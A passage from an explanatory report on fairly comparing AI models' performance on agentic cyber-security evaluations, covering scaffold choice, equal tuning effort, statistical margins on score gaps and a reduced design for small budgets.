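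The same approach can use all the results at once to estimate the effects of the AI model, the scaffold and the fit between them. NIST found that it often gives narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages do, and that its estimates of task difficulty can help identify faulty tasks. For example, a task that strong models fail and weak ones solve may be faulty.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Two or three cyber ranges are too few to estimate well how much ranges differ from one another, so the result would depend largely on the evaluator's assumptions. If the evaluator also publishes the simple paired difference, readers can see how much the statistical model changed the result.

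### Objections and published guidance

The same amount of tuning may help one model more than the other. A week of tuning might help an open-weight model with little agent training more than a polished closed one, or it might help the closed model more if the staff have worked with its earlier versions for years. An evaluator can partly address this by recording each model's score on the development tasks after every round of tuning. If one model is still improving when the time runs out, the evaluator should report that, because its final score is probably further from its ceiling.

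Published results do not always meet even the standard of equal effort. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in the paper that introduced its time horizons, and did lighter work on the rest. This is reasonable if those two models matter most, but it makes the measured gaps between them and the others less reliable.

An identical scaffold isn't neutral, as the scaffold experiments showed. Running each model in both the shared scaffold and its native one gives some idea of how much the choice of scaffold matters. A second shared scaffold from an unrelated team would test this further.

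Ceilings are harder to compare, because better elicitation could raise either model's score. METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound on the gap. If further work could add up to 10 points to either score in the crossed example, the 12-point native gap could be anywhere from 2 to 22 points. A report on ceilings should say how much work went into each model and avoid presenting the difference as a firm minimum.

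Most published guidance aims to stop evaluators underestimating a single model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage and fixing egregious failures. It cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve results as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. It also recommends sharing negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These practices help in a comparison too, but only if every model gets the same treatment.

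The Network's guidance comes closer to covering comparisons. The Network says that scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Agent tests are outside the guidance's main scope, though the Network says many of the practices apply to them.

The Network's suggested split of tasks also suits a large benchmark better than a small one. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, which would leave only 14 to 21 test tasks out of 70. Under the assumptions used above, the margin of error on the gap would be 13.5 points with 21 tasks and five attempts each, compared with 7.4 points with all 70. The Network adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. For a small hacking suite, it would be better to tune on a similar public benchmark and keep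 the whole suite for the final test.

A comparison can also be unfair if the evaluator has more access to one model's developer than to the other's. For its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and the tools and options available to the model. An evaluator who can ask a closed model's developer about these things, but has only a download page for the open-weight model, is likely to set up the closed model better. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by asking both developers for their recommended settings and publishing the replies.

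### A minimum version for small budgets

The full design takes 1,400 runs to test two models on 70 tasks, with two scaffolds and five attempts per task with each scaffold. Starace, an independent researcher, planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907, so tests of this size are feasible when the tasks are short. But half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete, mostly because of a software fault.

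Long ranges need fewer runs. At the prices AISI used, ten runs of "The Last Ones" in each of two scaffolds would cost about $1,700 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $24 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff time for tuning and reading transcripts would probably cost an institute more than the runs.

A small team could cut the design to about a quarter of its size:

- Run both models in one shared scaffold on 70 tasks, with two attempts at each. This takes 280 runs and gives a margin of about 10 points under the earlier assumptions. Using the same number of runs for five attempts at 28 tasks would give a margin of nearly 12.
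- Run each model in its native scaffold on 20 of those tasks, again with two attempts. These 80 runs can reveal a scaffold that doesn't work for one of the models, but they can't measure a 4-point effect.
- Set the same small limit on tuning for each model, such as one day and a handful of public tasks.
- Compare the open-weight model's host with the developer's service on a few long public tasks.
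- Search every transcript automatically, and read all the suspicious successes and a sample of each model's failures.
- Publish the settings, the result of every attempt and the interval on the gap.

Much of the software is free, including Inspect, the toolkit AISI uses for many of its own tests. AISI has also released a playbook of its engineering methods. Very small tests aren't worth analysing statistically. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for instance, describes software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

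A team can also decide how many runs to make during the test. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that choosing each prompt based on the results so far took fewer runs than testing every prompt equally often. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a method that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. The team must set the required precision in advance. If it keeps adding runs until the gap looks significant, it will too often report a gap that is due to chance.

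A single scaffold may be enough if the only aim is to rank models that are far apart. Starace cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds in which the ranking stayed stable even though the scores became harder to predict. An evaluator who wants to publish a gap in points or months needs at least the small check with native scaffolds. If the budget doesn't cover that check, the report should give the gap for one named scaffold at one stated budget, and leave out the lag in months.
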